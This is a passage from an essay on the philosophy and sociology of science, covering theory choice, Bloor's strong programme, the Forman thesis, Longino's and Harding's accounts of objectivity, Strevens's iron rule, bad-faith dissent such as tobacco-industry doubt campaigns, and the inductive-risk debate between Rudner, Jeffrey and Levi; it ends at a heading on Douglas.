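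Philosophers still dispute whether values can guide a choice without dictating it. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because people may choose their values as they please, while a criterion for theories should be right or wrong. The mathematics of voting raises another difficulty. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three values then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so counting them produces no winner. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied a general result of this kind, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, to Kuhn's values. If scientists have only such rankings, no method of combining them meets a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Marcoci and Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*,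 defend Kuhn by giving more weight to the subjective elements in his account. Okasha himself discussed a simpler response. Scientists often know how much more accurate one theory is than another, and Arrow's theorem applies only when they know nothing beyond the order.

### Reasons for some beliefs, social causes for others

Before Kuhn, most sociologists did not try to explain the content of science. Lynch and Coulter recall in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences* that sociologists studied how scientists win credit, why several people often make the same discovery at once and why colleagues resist new findings, but deferred to philosophers on the logic of science. Early historical work on social causes was similarly limited. In 1931 the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen traced the problems in Newton's *Principia* to the technical needs of early capitalism, and in 1938 the American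 sociologist Robert Merton credited Puritan ethics with encouraging English experimenters. Cala Vitery and Pohl Valero (2008) point out in *Mecánica cuántica acausal socialmente determinada* that on both accounts society influenced what scientists investigated, but nature still determined what they found.

Philosophers had encouraged this restraint by leaving only discovery to other disciplines. Reichenbach's reason, given in 1951 and quoted in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery* (Arabatzis, 2006), was that no logical rules could be used to build a "discovery machine". But the acceptance of theories also has causes, and someone has to explain them. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan proposed dividing up that task with an "arationality assumption", under which sociologists may explain a belief only when its rational merits do not. For example, if a mathematician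 accepts a theorem after following a sound proof, the proof explains the belief and a sociologist has nothing to add. A sociologist could look for a social cause, such as a feud with the theorem's author, if the mathematician followed the proof and still rejected the theorem.

David Bloor had already attacked this way of dividing the work in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), which gave the "strong programme" its name and its four tenets:

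- Causality: sociologists should look for the conditions that bring beliefs about, which include social conditions among others.
- Impartiality: they should explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and rational beliefs as well as irrational ones.
- Symmetry: they should use the same types of cause on both sides.
- Reflexivity: their explanations should apply to sociology too.

Symmetry is the tenet that conflicts with Laudan's rule. Bloor defended it by comparison with other sciences. Physiologists explain both health and disease, and engineers use one theory of mechanics for bridges that stand and bridges that fall. Bloor argued that philosophers wrongly treat only false beliefs as needing a cause when they assume that reason leads people to the truth unless something interferes. The truth of a theory cannot by itself make anyone believe it. People believe things because of what they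 have seen, read and learned from others, whether they turn out to be right or wrong.

In 1982, Barry Barnes and Bloor also argued that social causes are at work even where reasons seem to explain everything. A defender of Laudan's rule says that a chemist believed in oxygen because the evidence was good. But the evidence persuaded the chemist only because the chemist already held certain standards of good evidence, and a sociologist can trace those standards to teachers, textbooks and colleagues.

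### Forman's physicists

Sociologists needed examples from physics, where social explanation seemed least likely to succeed. The American historian Paul Forman supplied the most famous one in *Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory, 1918–1927* (1971). He argued that many German physicists gave up causality, the principle that the state of the world at one moment fixes what happens next, because they wanted to win back the approval of a hostile public.

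In the summer of 1918 German scientists expected victory and a share of the credit. The education minister announced 300,000 marks for a new institute at Göttingen that the mathematician Felix Klein had been requesting. Germany lost the war that autumn, and the institute was built only about ten years later, with American money. Educated Germans turned against the confident rationalism of the pre-war years. Oswald Spengler's bestseller *The Decline of the West* treated causality as the mark of a rigid, lifeless way of understanding the world. According to Forman, most German physicists and mathematicians read the book closely because Spengler wrote so much about their subjects.

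In Forman's model, scientists with high prestige can ignore the fashions of the surrounding culture. When they lose prestige, they try to recover it by changing their public image and sometimes their doctrines. His main evidence was speeches, usually published, that German professors gave to audiences from the whole university.

Hermann Weyl came out against strict causality in August 1920, without mentioning the quantum. Walter Schottky, Richard von Mises and Walther Nernst followed between June and October 1921. As recently as February 1920, von Mises had treated causal explanation as simply what physicists do. Erwin Schrödinger and Reichenbach joined them later. All this happened before 1925, when Werner Heisenberg produced the first version of quantum mechanics. Forman concluded that German physicists turned against causality mainly to bring their theories into line with the values around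 them.

Kojevnikov (2022) reports in *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* that Forman also found that British physicists, who worked in a less hostile culture, were much less committed to abandoning causality, and that Americans were largely indifferent to the question. Kojevnikov also cites a letter to Niels Bohr, sent soon after the war, in which Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist at Leiden, described an "uncannily intensive reaction against rationalism" and predicted that professors would soon face "mystical" students. The letter confirms that physicists noticed the mood. But the Netherlands had been neutral, so defeat cannot fully explain the mood.

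Forman admitted that his model was incomplete. Einstein, Max Planck and Wilhelm Wien worked in the same culture but defended causality. Forman found that the physicists most willing to abandon causality tended to be politically progressive by the standards of German professors, or unusually interested in modern literature, while its defenders, apart from Einstein, were mostly conservative. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011), in *The Forman Thesis*, describe the opposite pattern, in which defenders of causality often supported the Republic. On either account, physicists under similar pressure responded differently, and Forman accepted that personality and intellectual biography must explain why.

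### Timing and physics

Franz Exner, a physicist in Vienna, was the earliest of Forman's cases. He denied strict causality in lectures he published in 1919, at the age of seventy. Forman conceded that Exner may have worked out the argument much earlier, and noted that it owed almost nothing to the philosophy that was fashionable after the war. Exner's doubts about causality therefore cannot show how defeat in the war affected physics.

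Physicists also had scientific reasons for doubting causality. They already described radioactive decay by a law of chance, which gives the proportion of atoms that will break up in an hour but not which ones. During the war, Einstein used probabilities to describe how atoms emit light, and he considered it a weakness of his theory that it left the moment and direction of each emission to chance. In 1980 the historian John Hendry argued that physicists had strong reasons within physics for rejecting causality, and that Forman had not shown a widespread rejection before 1925. Hendry accepted that physicists knew about the public's hostility to causality and that it influenced their attitudes. Kojevnikov replies that reasons within physics do not by themselves explain the coincidence in time. His reply is reasonable, and the two explanations are compatible, since a physicist with an unsolved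 problem may be quicker to try a radical solution that the public would welcome.

The careers of individual physicists are harder to fit to Forman's model. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average, and not in each encounter between light and an atom. Schrödinger was enthusiastic, while Wolfgang Pauli called the proposal a "reactionary Copenhagen Putsch". After experiments refuted it, Pauli declared that probability had no place in the fundamental laws of physics. Within about two years both men had changed sides. Schrödinger's new wave theory seemed to offer a picture of atomic processes, and he no longer wanted those processes to be random. Pauli had shown that Schrödinger's waves could give the probability of finding an electron at a given place, and he defended the statistical view from then on. The surrounding culture had not reversed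 in that time. Kojevnikov calls the changes opportunistic, but each man was protecting his own latest result. That is a social motive of a kind, since scientists gain credit from their results, but it comes from inside the profession.

A later paper by Forman suggests that the culture shaped what physicists said about quantum mechanics rather than the theory itself. He found "little connection between quantum mechanics and the philosophic constructions placed on it". A Soviet example supports him. In the 1930s Abram Joffe, the leading organiser of Soviet physics, had to recommend the theory to Marxists, who regarded causality as sacrosanct. He told them that quantum mechanics was statistical but still causal. German physicists, using the same equations, had advertised the individuality of atomic particles, but Joffe praised the theory for abolishing it, which suited an audience of collectivists.

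Accepting the equations did not require physicists to give up causality, either. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a version of the theory that makes the same predictions as the standard one, but in which particles follow definite paths and every event has a sufficient cause. Carson and colleagues credit Bohm and the later work of John Bell with persuading physicists that causal interpretations are possible. This strengthens Forman's case, because critics can't simply reply that physicists had no choice but to reject causality. Cultural pressure probably did make German physicists quicker to announce the end of causality and more emphatic about it. The evidence that it led them to their equations is much weaker, since those equations predicted atomic spectra and physicists in very different cultures adopted them.

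Historians have moved away from describing physicists as surrendering to their surroundings. Norton Wise, for example, proposed that physicists took part in their culture and used it as a resource. Kojevnikov says that cultural historians now accept the influence of culture on science almost without asking for proof. Forman is less satisfied, reporting in *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity* (2022) that few historians and even fewer philosophers have affirmed his thesis.

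### Evidence as a cause

Bohr's proposal about energy is also a test of the general argument for symmetry. A theory that made the basic laws of nature statistical should have appealed to anyone anxious to please Spengler's readers. But in 1925 Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger recorded light scattering off electrons in Berlin and found that the scattered light and the recoiling electron appeared together far more often than Bohr's theory allowed. Bohr then gave up the theory. The measurements caused physicists to change their minds and were also a good reason to do so. A sociologist looking for the causes of belief will therefore find that evidence is one of them, and Bloor's first tenet allows evidence as a cause.

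The dispute is then about what "the same types of cause" means. Laudan, replying to Bloor in 1981, accepted symmetry between true and false beliefs. Newton's theory was inexact, but people accepted it for the same kinds of reasons that later led them to accept Einstein's. He rejected symmetry between rational and irrational beliefs, because a person who weighs evidence and a person who ignores it form their beliefs in different ways. Bloor's comparison with bridges seems to favour Laudan, because engineers apply the same mechanics to both bridges but cite rusted bolts in explaining only one.

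Underdetermination supports the sociologists' view less than they hoped. The philosopher Mary Hesse thought it only a short step from the claim that logic and evidence do not fix a choice of theory to the claim that social factors explain it. Laudan objected that the step is large. Scientists may have no rival theory that fits the evidence. Even when they do, the fact that evidence and logic leave the choice open does not show that social interests settle it, or, as Intemann pointed out, that political values are allowed to. A historian has to show case by case that social interests settled the choice, as Forman tried to do. Pauli and Schrödinger faced a real choice between interpretations, and their own research seems to explain their decisions better than the mood of the country does.

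Bloor has repeatedly denied saying that evidence has no effect on belief or that knowledge is purely social. In 1999 he illustrated his position with a dispute over electric charge. Robert Millikan, in Chicago, measured the charges on oil drops and concluded that charge comes in multiples of one smallest unit, the charge of the electron. Felix Ehrenhaft, in Vienna, measured tiny metal particles and reported smaller charges. If electrons exist, they acted on both men's instruments, so they cannot explain why the two disagreed. A historian must look for another cause of the disagreement.

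This is a good answer to critics who accuse Bloor of ignoring the world, but a weaker defence of symmetry. Millikan and Ehrenhaft used different particles and methods, so the quality of their measurements may explain part of their disagreement. Historians also want to know why almost all physicists eventually sided with Millikan, and the behaviour of electrons in many later experiments is surely part of the reason.

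Barnes and Bloor go further and conclude that no standard of evidence is rational in any sense beyond local acceptance. This does not follow from the fact that people learn their standards from others. How a child learns to add does not determine whether her sums are right. The sociologists reply that anyone who defends a standard must rely on another standard, which also has a history. They are right that nobody can check every standard without relying on one. But this applies equally to every belief, so it gives no reason to trust a measurement less than a rumour.

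Critics have also used reflexivity against the strong programme. If social causes explain all belief, they explain belief in the strong programme too, and critics ask why anyone should then accept it. Bloor replied that a social cause does not make a belief false. Forman's work illustrates this. He based his model partly on the United States around 1970, where he saw scientists adjusting their ideals to a public that had turned against them. His experience may explain why he looked for the same thing in Germany, but readers still have to judge his thesis by the speeches and the dates. Anyone who defends the strong programme in this way accepts that the cause of a belief is separate from the case for it, as followers of Reichenbach had long maintained.

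## The view that criticism by others is part of justification

Sociologists and philosophers reached a stalemate over what explains scientific belief. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Longino blames an assumption both sides share, that a way of forming beliefs cannot be both rational and social. She holds that criticism by others is part of justification. If so, objectivity belongs to communities more than to the individuals in them.

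### Public criticism and Merton's norms

Popper said something similar in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in a chapter on an earlier school of sociologists who held that people's place in society shapes all their thinking. He did not claim that scientists are free of prejudice. In a passage reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he wrote that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and cannot come from one scientist's efforts to be objective. A physicist may be certain that a theory is unassailable, but rivals will take this as a challenge, and they can appeal to experiments that anyone with the right training can repeat.

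Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that happened to agree with the results of other scientists. Crusoe's work would still be deficient, because nobody else could check his results or correct the prejudices that came from his peculiar history. Jarvie (2023), in *Popper’s Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, suggests reading Popper's earlier *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in the light of the later book in which Crusoe appears. The two books fit together well, because the earlier one excludes the inventor's psychology from the logic of science but doesn't suggest that inventors should do the testing alone.

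Scientists do not always welcome criticism, so something must make them put up with it. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, attributed this to four norms:

- Universalism: scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it. Merton remarked that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia that a chemist of Jewish descent had invented.
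- "Communism", in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Secrecy therefore counts as a fault, even in someone as modest as the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished.
- Disinterestedness: scientists may have all sorts of motives, but the profession makes it in their interest to report honestly.
- Organised scepticism: scientists should suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even about beliefs that a church or government wants people to respect without question.

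Scientists learn these norms from teaching and example, and their colleagues punish violations. Merton thought fraud was almost unknown in science. He saw no evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, and credited "rigorous policing" by fellow experts. He was too optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who falsified data on class and intelligence, and Andrew Wakefield, who claimed in 1998 that a common vaccine was linked to autism. The journal that published Wakefield's paper took twelve years to retract it. Scientists repeat only some experiments and take many other results on trust, so a cheat is less likely to be caught than Merton supposed.

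Individual scientists are also less detached than the norms suggest. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and reported in 1974 that many of them thought good research required strong commitment to one's own hypothesis. This does little to weaken Popper's view or Merton's, because a group of equally stubborn rivals can be sceptical even when none of its members is sceptical about his or her own ideas.

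### Longino's argument

In Popper's account, critics help to find out whether a theory conflicts with an observation, but they do not change the logic of testing, because the conflict exists whether or not anybody points it out. Longino argues that criticism has a larger role, because evidence supports a hypothesis only given other assumptions.

Suppose researchers find that girls whose bodies produced unusually high levels of male hormones before birth play more roughly than other girls. This finding supports the claim that hormones cause rough play only if hormones can shape that kind of behaviour. Someone who thinks the hormones merely accompany the real cause will interpret the same figures differently. The finding describes hormone levels and play, while the hypothesis is about causes, so logic alone cannot connect them. Longino calls the beliefs that connect them background assumptions.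 Scientists need these assumptions even when they are considering a single theory, whereas Neurath's auxiliary motive was needed only when several theories fitted the evidence equally well.

These assumptions can carry social values that nobody notices. A researcher who assumes that girls are naturally gentle may never ask whether parents treated the girls in the study differently. Careful scientists can guard against their individual preferences, but care will not help if everyone in the field has the same preference. Repeating the study will not help either, because those who repeat it will make the same assumption. People who do not share the assumption are more likely to notice it and ask others to defend it.

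Longino concludes that justification has a social part. A result is acceptable to a community at a given time if two conditions hold. The community's data must support the result, given reasoning and background assumptions that have survived criticism from as many points of view as are then available. The community must also be organised so that criticism is effective, which requires four things:

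- Venues: critics need recognised places to publish and discuss objections, such as journals and conferences.
- Uptake: members must respond to criticism, and over time their beliefs must change in ways that reflect it.
- Public standards: critics and their targets need shared aims, methods and ethical rules to appeal to. These standards limit what counts as a legitimate objection, but people may criticise the standards too.
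- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: every point of view begins with a claim to be heard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or answer it.

Longino also distinguishes a narrow kind of justification, which requires a result to survive criticism from within its own community, from a broad kind, which includes criticism from outside. Outsiders matter because insiders may all have the same blind spot. Under the broad kind, people who are not scientists can legitimately affect what scientists accept, provided they do so by offering objections.

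### Hunters and gatherers

The standard example comes from accounts of human evolution. At the 1966 "Man the Hunter" conference in Chicago, the anthropologists Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster attributed human intelligence, emotions and social life to the success of hunting, which they took to be men's work. On this account, early stone tools were for killing and butchering animals, and men had to plan and cooperate to use them well.

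Sally Slocum replied in 1971 with the essay "Woman the Gatherer", and Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman developed a rival account later in the decade. They argued that mothers who had to find plant food and share it with their children needed tools and intelligence as much as hunters did. The same stones could have been used to dig up roots or prepare plants. Elliott writes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that the evidence did not settle which activity was more important, and that anthropologists' values had inclined them towards the one they associated with men.

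Some of the evidence against the hunting account had been available from the start. At the Chicago conference itself, Richard Lee reported that the !Kung people of the Kalahari got most of their food, by weight, from plants, which women mostly gathered. Anthropologists later also found ways to test what the stone tools were used for. In 1981 Lawrence Keeley and Nicholas Toth examined 56 tools from Kenya, about one and a half million years old, under a microscope. Of the nine with wear they could interpret, four had cut meat, three had worked wood and two had cut soft plants. The wear does not show whether a man or a woman held the tool.

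Slocum and her successors showed that the stones were weaker evidence for man the hunter than they had seemed before anyone proposed an alternative. They did not refute the hunting account, and Longino thought that their own account also depended on assumptions about the sexes that the fossils could not support.

A follower of Reichenbach can describe all this while still separating discovery from justification. Feminism led some anthropologists to a new hypothesis, and the diets and the tools are the evidence for and against it. On this description, criticism helps people find out how well supported a claim is, but does not add to its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Laudan, Alvin Goldman and Susan Haack, for whom public knowledge is the sum of many individuals' sound judgements.

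For most assumptions, this seems the better description. Researchers can test whether parents treat some girls differently, and the answer does not depend on who asked. Longino's case is stronger for assumptions that nobody yet knows how to test. A community has no direct evidence for these, so its best reason for relying on them may be that people with very different outlooks have tried and failed to find fault with them. An assumption can still survive criticism and be false, as Longino accepts. She does not require scientists to drop an assumption just because its support is weak, only to be less confident in it.

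Longino also gives values less power over conclusions than her critics might expect. If a well-supported theory would harm some group in society, she counts this as a reason to develop an alternative, not as a direct reason to reject the theory. For example, a person committed to equality might respond to a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores by investigating Claude Steele's proposal that anxiety lowers some groups' performance. The alternative would need equally good evidence. Intemann's objection therefore has less force against her than against philosophers who would let political values decide between theories.

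### Harding's strong objectivity

Sandra Harding, another American philosopher, thought that scientists should examine the context of discovery itself. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), she argued that the usual methods of science, such as controls and statistical tests, start too late, after people's values have already influenced their choice of hypotheses. If everyone who tests a hypothesis has the same values, the tests will not detect them. Harding called this "weak objectivity".

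Harding's "strong objectivity" requires scientists to study themselves as carefully as they study nature. They should ask who chose the problem, whose lives made it look like a problem, and which explanations nobody thought of. Harding recommended starting from the lives of people with little power. This advice comes from standpoint theory, according to which the accepted theories of an unequal society tend to reflect the interests of its powerful members, and people excluded from power are a likely source of alternatives.

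Harding was right that the choice of hypotheses affects how much a successful test shows. A theory that has outperformed only one weak rival has less support than one that has outperformed every serious alternative, and identifying the missing alternatives takes some knowledge of the context of discovery. But scientists can use the history of a hypothesis only to decide where to look. Anthropologists who learned that men had devised the hunting account still needed a rival account and a way to test it. The claim about powerless people is also less secure than the claim about missing alternatives, because exclusion may help a person notice what others overlook but may also deprive that person of training and data. Longino avoids this difficulty by asking for many points of view without saying in advance which is best.

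### The iron rule

Longino and Harding want scientists to bring their values into the open. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), attributes the success of modern science to a rule that keeps values out of what scientists publish. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, he states that scientists must try to settle every argument by empirical testing. An experiment or measurement counts as a test between two hypotheses if one of them, together with its supporting assumptions, can explain a possible outcome that the other cannot.

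Strevens's example is an early nineteenth-century dispute over heat. Some physicists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and others thought it was the motion of small particles. Strevens imagines two of them sending heat through a vacuum with a pane of glass in the way. If heat crosses empty space as rays, the glass should hardly slow it, but a fluid should take time to seep through. The loser can always save the theory by changing an assumption, for instance by supposing that glass is full of tiny holes. Both sides will then agree on what to test next. The "iron rule" sets how they continue the argument but leaves them to decide what to believe.

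Ambition therefore does no harm, and even helps. Andrew Schally, who shared a Nobel Prize with his rival Roger Guillemin, estimated that he had processed tissue from 160,000 pigs to obtain less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. Strevens attributes this persistence largely to a lust for victory. Rhetoric would not have won the contest, so Schally put his energy into producing data.

The report of the 1919 eclipse illustrates the difference between private reasoning and public argument. One of the telescopes in Brazil gave a figure of 0.86 seconds of arc, close to the Newtonian prediction. Arthur Eddington and his co-authors gave its photographs little weight because they were out of focus. But blurring alone would not have made the figure misleading. The scale of the images would have had to change, and they had no independent evidence that it had. Strevens, in *The Drive for Objectivity*,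 thinks that Eddington was swayed by the elegance of relativity and by a wish to reconcile British and German scientists. Neither motive appears in the paper, which consists almost entirely of measurements and calculations. Strevens calls this removal of personal judgement "sterilization". It lets readers who disagree about the telescope draw their own conclusions from the same figures.

Strevens is probably too hard on Eddington. The historian of physics Daniel Kennefick has argued that Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, who was not enthusiastic about relativity, was responsible for discounting the Brazilian photographs. When astronomers remeasured them in 1979, they got a figure much closer to Einstein's. The fact that they could remeasure the photographs supports Strevens's larger point about the value of a plain record.

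The rule excludes even reasons that a scientist considers excellent. Whewell believed that God had repeatedly created new species, and that theologians could learn something of God's plans. Yet Strevens recounts in *The Supremacy of Observation* that Whewell insisted theology must never influence geology. He could combine the two in a popular religious book, but not in a scientific publication.

According to Strevens, scientists absorb the rule during their training. Editors and referees then enforce it, for example by rejecting a geology article that cites Genesis as evidence. The rule preserves something close to the separation that Reichenbach and Popper wanted, but scientists follow it partly because their profession penalises those who don't.

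The rule's weakness is that a biased argument can obey it. Washburn and Lancaster wrote about tools and animals, and did not offer a preference for men as evidence. Sterilization may even make background assumptions harder to criticise, since authors leave them out. *The Machine Stops*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, summarises Strevens's thesis as the claim that controlling how people argue leads them to the truth, or close to it. This is plausible if rival theories eventually get tested, but as Longino says, people with different assumptions still have to propose those rivals.

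### Telling criticism from pressure

If penalties help to keep science objective, defenders of science cannot object to all penalties. They need to distinguish those that support criticism from those that replace it. The norms of Merton and Strevens suggest a way to do this, because they penalise people for how they argue and not for what they conclude. The test is whether the same penalty would apply if the result had been the opposite. For example, a journal that rejects every drug trial without a control group is enforcing a standard, but if it overlooks the missing control group whenever the drug succeeds, it is putting pressure on researchers to report success.

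Referees do not always pass this test. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. They judged the methods much more harshly when the results contradicted their own views. Each reviewer could have cited a genuine flaw, so a researcher whose paper was rejected might have been unable to tell criticism from pressure. Mahoney could see the difference only by comparing many reviews.

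Another sign that something is criticism rather than pressure is that a scientist can answer it with evidence. A researcher told to add a control group can add one and resubmit the paper, but a geneticist threatened with prison by a government cannot remove the threat by doing a better experiment. This is also why uptake matters in Longino's account. If critics keep repeating an objection regardless of the replies, it no longer works as criticism, even if it was a good objection at first.

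### Dissent in bad faith

Companies have learned to imitate criticism. On the corporate manipulation of science, Elliott and Richards's *An Introduction to Values and Science* cites *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies, from the 1950s on, paid for research and publicity to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain. In a 1969 memo, an executive called doubt "our product."

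Some of the objections were reasonable at first. The British statistician Ronald Fisher, who consulted for the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking was harmless and a hidden factor explained the whole difference, that factor had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of a gene like that. Fisher's question was reasonable despite his connection with the industry, and answering it strengthened the case against smoking.

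A rule against dissenters with bad motives would therefore exclude some useful objections. It would also be hard to apply, since motives are difficult to see and scientists on every side have interests. Longino's conditions work better. Under them, Fisher was entitled to an answer in the 1950s, but scientists can ignore a company that repeats his objection without addressing Cornfield's calculation. They still require somebody to decide whether an answer was good enough, and that will often be the scientists under criticism.

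The tobacco companies needed only to convince smokers and legislators, not cancer researchers, that experts were still divided. Every reply from a researcher could make that division look more real. Merton had warned that people can most easily abuse scientific authority when they address the public, who often cannot tell a genuine claim from a spurious one.

In 2015 Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a limit that takes account of such harm. They argued that dissent is likely to damage science when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, it trades more risk to the public for less risk to producers, and those two risks fall on different people. The tobacco campaign meets these conditions well. But Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Intemann argued in *The Fight Against Doubt*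 (2018) that no such criteria reliably identify bad dissent. Scientists disagree about what their standards require, and a profession that restricts dissent may silence good objections and lose public trust.

Their worry is serious if failing the test means exclusion from journals or the loss of a job, but much less so if scientists only stop writing new replies. They can publish one careful answer, refer later critics to it, and reopen the question when somebody brings new evidence. This would not have kept the tobacco companies' advertisements out of the newspapers, but it would have spared researchers from repeatedly answering the same objection.

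## The view that the costs of error set the standard of proof

Cornfield's calculation made it hard to attribute smokers' lung cancer to a hidden gene, but it did not make the link with smoking certain. Evidence never makes a general hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Many philosophers hold that this decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Reichenbach, called the risk of such a mistake "inductive risk".

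### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that most earlier attacks on value-free science were too weak. Critics had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have likes and dislikes as everyone does. Defenders could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their likes and dislikes out of it. Rudner looked instead for a value judgement that nobody could remove from the research itself:

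1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, in their role as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

Rudner's examples came from factories. People want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but they need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He thought the point was general, though. He wondered how high a probability the builders of the first atomic bomb had demanded for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question in that form.

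Statisticians make such decisions openly when they choose a significance level. At a level of 5 per cent, a test of a harmless chemical will give a false positive about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He thought that scientists who decide by habit lose control of part of their method, though he did not claim that every scientist consciously weighs the harm of a mistake.

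### Deriving the threshold

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from the ordinary rule of decision theory, which is to choose the option with the best expected result. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, given the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C2 the cost of rejecting it, or failing to accept it, if it is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

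expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × C1

expected cost of not accepting = p × C2

Accepting is the better choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2. Adding p × C1 to both sides turns this into C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the rule is:

accept if p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose that in each of two villages, the evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that the well is contaminated. In the first village, the suspected contaminant is deadly, and accepting the hypothesis means drinking bottled water for a week. Missing contamination there would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. In the second, the contaminant causes mild stomach aches, and accepting the hypothesis means closing the only well for good, so a false alarm would be nine times as bad as a miss.

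| | Deadly contaminant, cheap remedy | Mild contaminant, costly remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a falsehood (C1) | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of rejecting a truth (C2) | 9 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost of accepting | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Expected cost of not accepting | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Decision at p = 0.6 | Accept | Do not accept |

The probability is 0.6 in both villages whatever the costs of error, because the price of bottled water is not evidence about what is in a well. The costs affect only what the villagers should do given that probability, so the formula is consistent with the argument that a threat is not evidence.

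The formula also implies that we should sometimes accept a hypothesis that is probably false, though Rudner's examples obscure this. With a threshold of 0.1, the first village should accept that its well is contaminated even if the probability is only 0.2. That is sensible if "accept" means "buy bottled water", but it would be strange if it meant "believe".

### Jeffrey and Levi on what scientists accept

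Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's opening premise. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to inject it into a child, and a vet into a pet monkey. If wrongly trusting the vaccine is 99 times as bad for the child as wrongly discarding it, the doctor should use it only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.99. If it is four times as bad for the monkey, the vet's threshold is 0.8. So if the probability is 0.95, the vet should use the batch but the doctor should not.

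A scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe must therefore fail the doctor or the vet. Applying the stricter standard to both does not help, because the monkey then goes without a vaccine it should have had. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which people may use in countless ways, each with different consequences if the law is wrong. A scientist who instead reports a probability of 0.95 that the batch is safe serves both the doctor and the vet, because each can decide whether that is high enough.

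Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to determine that the probability is 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses, including those about probabilities, is not a scientist's job. This answer has some force, since a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a statement about how confident to be. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for the probabilistic view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to calculate such probabilities, and that physics textbooks state their laws without assigning them probabilities.

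Rudner's point applies better to public reports than to private confidence. To publish a figure, a scientist has to stop checking it, round it off and put it in words that readers understand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. An author whose confidence hovers around 90 per cent must choose one phrase, and either may mislead. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that there are deep practical reasons why scientific advisers cannot avoid value judgements when they communicate their results. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, adds that even recommending a method of calculating probabilities is a decision when no method is objectively correct.

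The American philosopher Isaac Levi made a different objection in 1960. As Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) recount in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, he rejected Rudner's unstated premise that accepting a hypothesis as true is the same as choosing to act on it for some particular purpose. Engineers, for example, use Newton's mechanics while knowing that it is inexact, and villagers may buy bottled water while believing that their well is probably clean. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's later defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi.

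Levi seems to be right about belief. The costs of error can justify acting on a hypothesis whose probability is 0.2, but not believing it. But much research leads to a public verdict, such as that a drug is safe or that a chemical causes cancer, and officials act on these verdicts. Issuing one is therefore an action with consequences, and Rudner's argument largely applies to it.

### Douglas on direct and indirect roles

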